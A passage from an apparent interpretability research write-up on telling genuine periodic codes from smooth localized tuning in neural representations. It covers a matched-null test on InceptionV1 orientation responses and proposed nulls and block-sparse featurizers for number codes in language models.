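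This looks like a periodic code that localized neurons and latents had hidden. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and read a periodic mechanism into localized tuning. Any response on a circle is a sum of waves, and smooth localized responses produce clean waves under PCA. A periodic representation may also exist without being used in the computation, like Llama's circle of months. Finding waves with two and three cycles is therefore weak evidence of a periodic mechanism.

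### The matched null and its limits

Fel and colleagues checked the higher waves against a matched null, an artificial input to the same block. To build it, they kept the part of InceptionV1's response that completes one cycle per turn and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength, independent from one orientation to the next. They then passed this input through the block and repeated the analysis. The table gives the percentage of variance at each number of cycles.

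| | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Output of the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Output of the block for the null | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The real output had more than 300 times as much power as the null at two and three cycles. The block was active at every orientation, so it acted as a linear map and could not have created these waves itself. A pure one-cycle input produced a pure one-cycle output. The network's own response contained even larger shares of the two- and three-cycle waves.

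The result does not come from noise or the featurizer, but it could still come from a localized code, because the power falls steadily from one cycle to four, as it does for overlapping bumps on a ring. The earlier localized code for 12 values on a ring would also have far more power than a noise null at two and three cycles. The data show that the curve bends through more than two dimensions, but not that the network uses separate modules with periods of 180° and 120°.

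For numbers, the null should have the kernel of a smooth localized code. A researcher could measure the average similarity between number vectors at each numerical difference, fit a single-peaked curve to it, and generate artificial vectors with that kernel. They would then run the real and artificial vectors through the same SAE and Fourier analysis. If the real vectors' power at period 10 greatly exceeded the null's, but their power at neighbouring frequencies did not, smooth tuning could not explain the spike at period 10. The rotation test would still have to show that the model uses this periodic component.

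### Blocks for number codes

Fel and colleagues applied their featurizers to vision models, an image generator and artificial data, but not to number codes. Related methods with multidimensional units exist for language models, but it seems no one has run these tests on numbers with them. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity does not match the structure of language well, just as an ordinary SAE does not match a mixture of curves.

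A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a linear component occupies eight dimensions. An eight-dimensional block could hold the whole helix, so there would be no localized latents to misread. But the same block could also hold the curve for Haiku's character count, which needs about six dimensions, so the researcher would still have to examine the kernel inside the block to tell which kind of code it contains.

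Even with smaller blocks, the selection rule does not favour separating the periods into one block per circle. All the components of a number are present whenever the number is, so their blocks would always be active together. Four two-dimensional blocks can rebuild the same eight-dimensional space however they divide it, and a block that mixes periods 5 and 10 does as well as one that isolates either.
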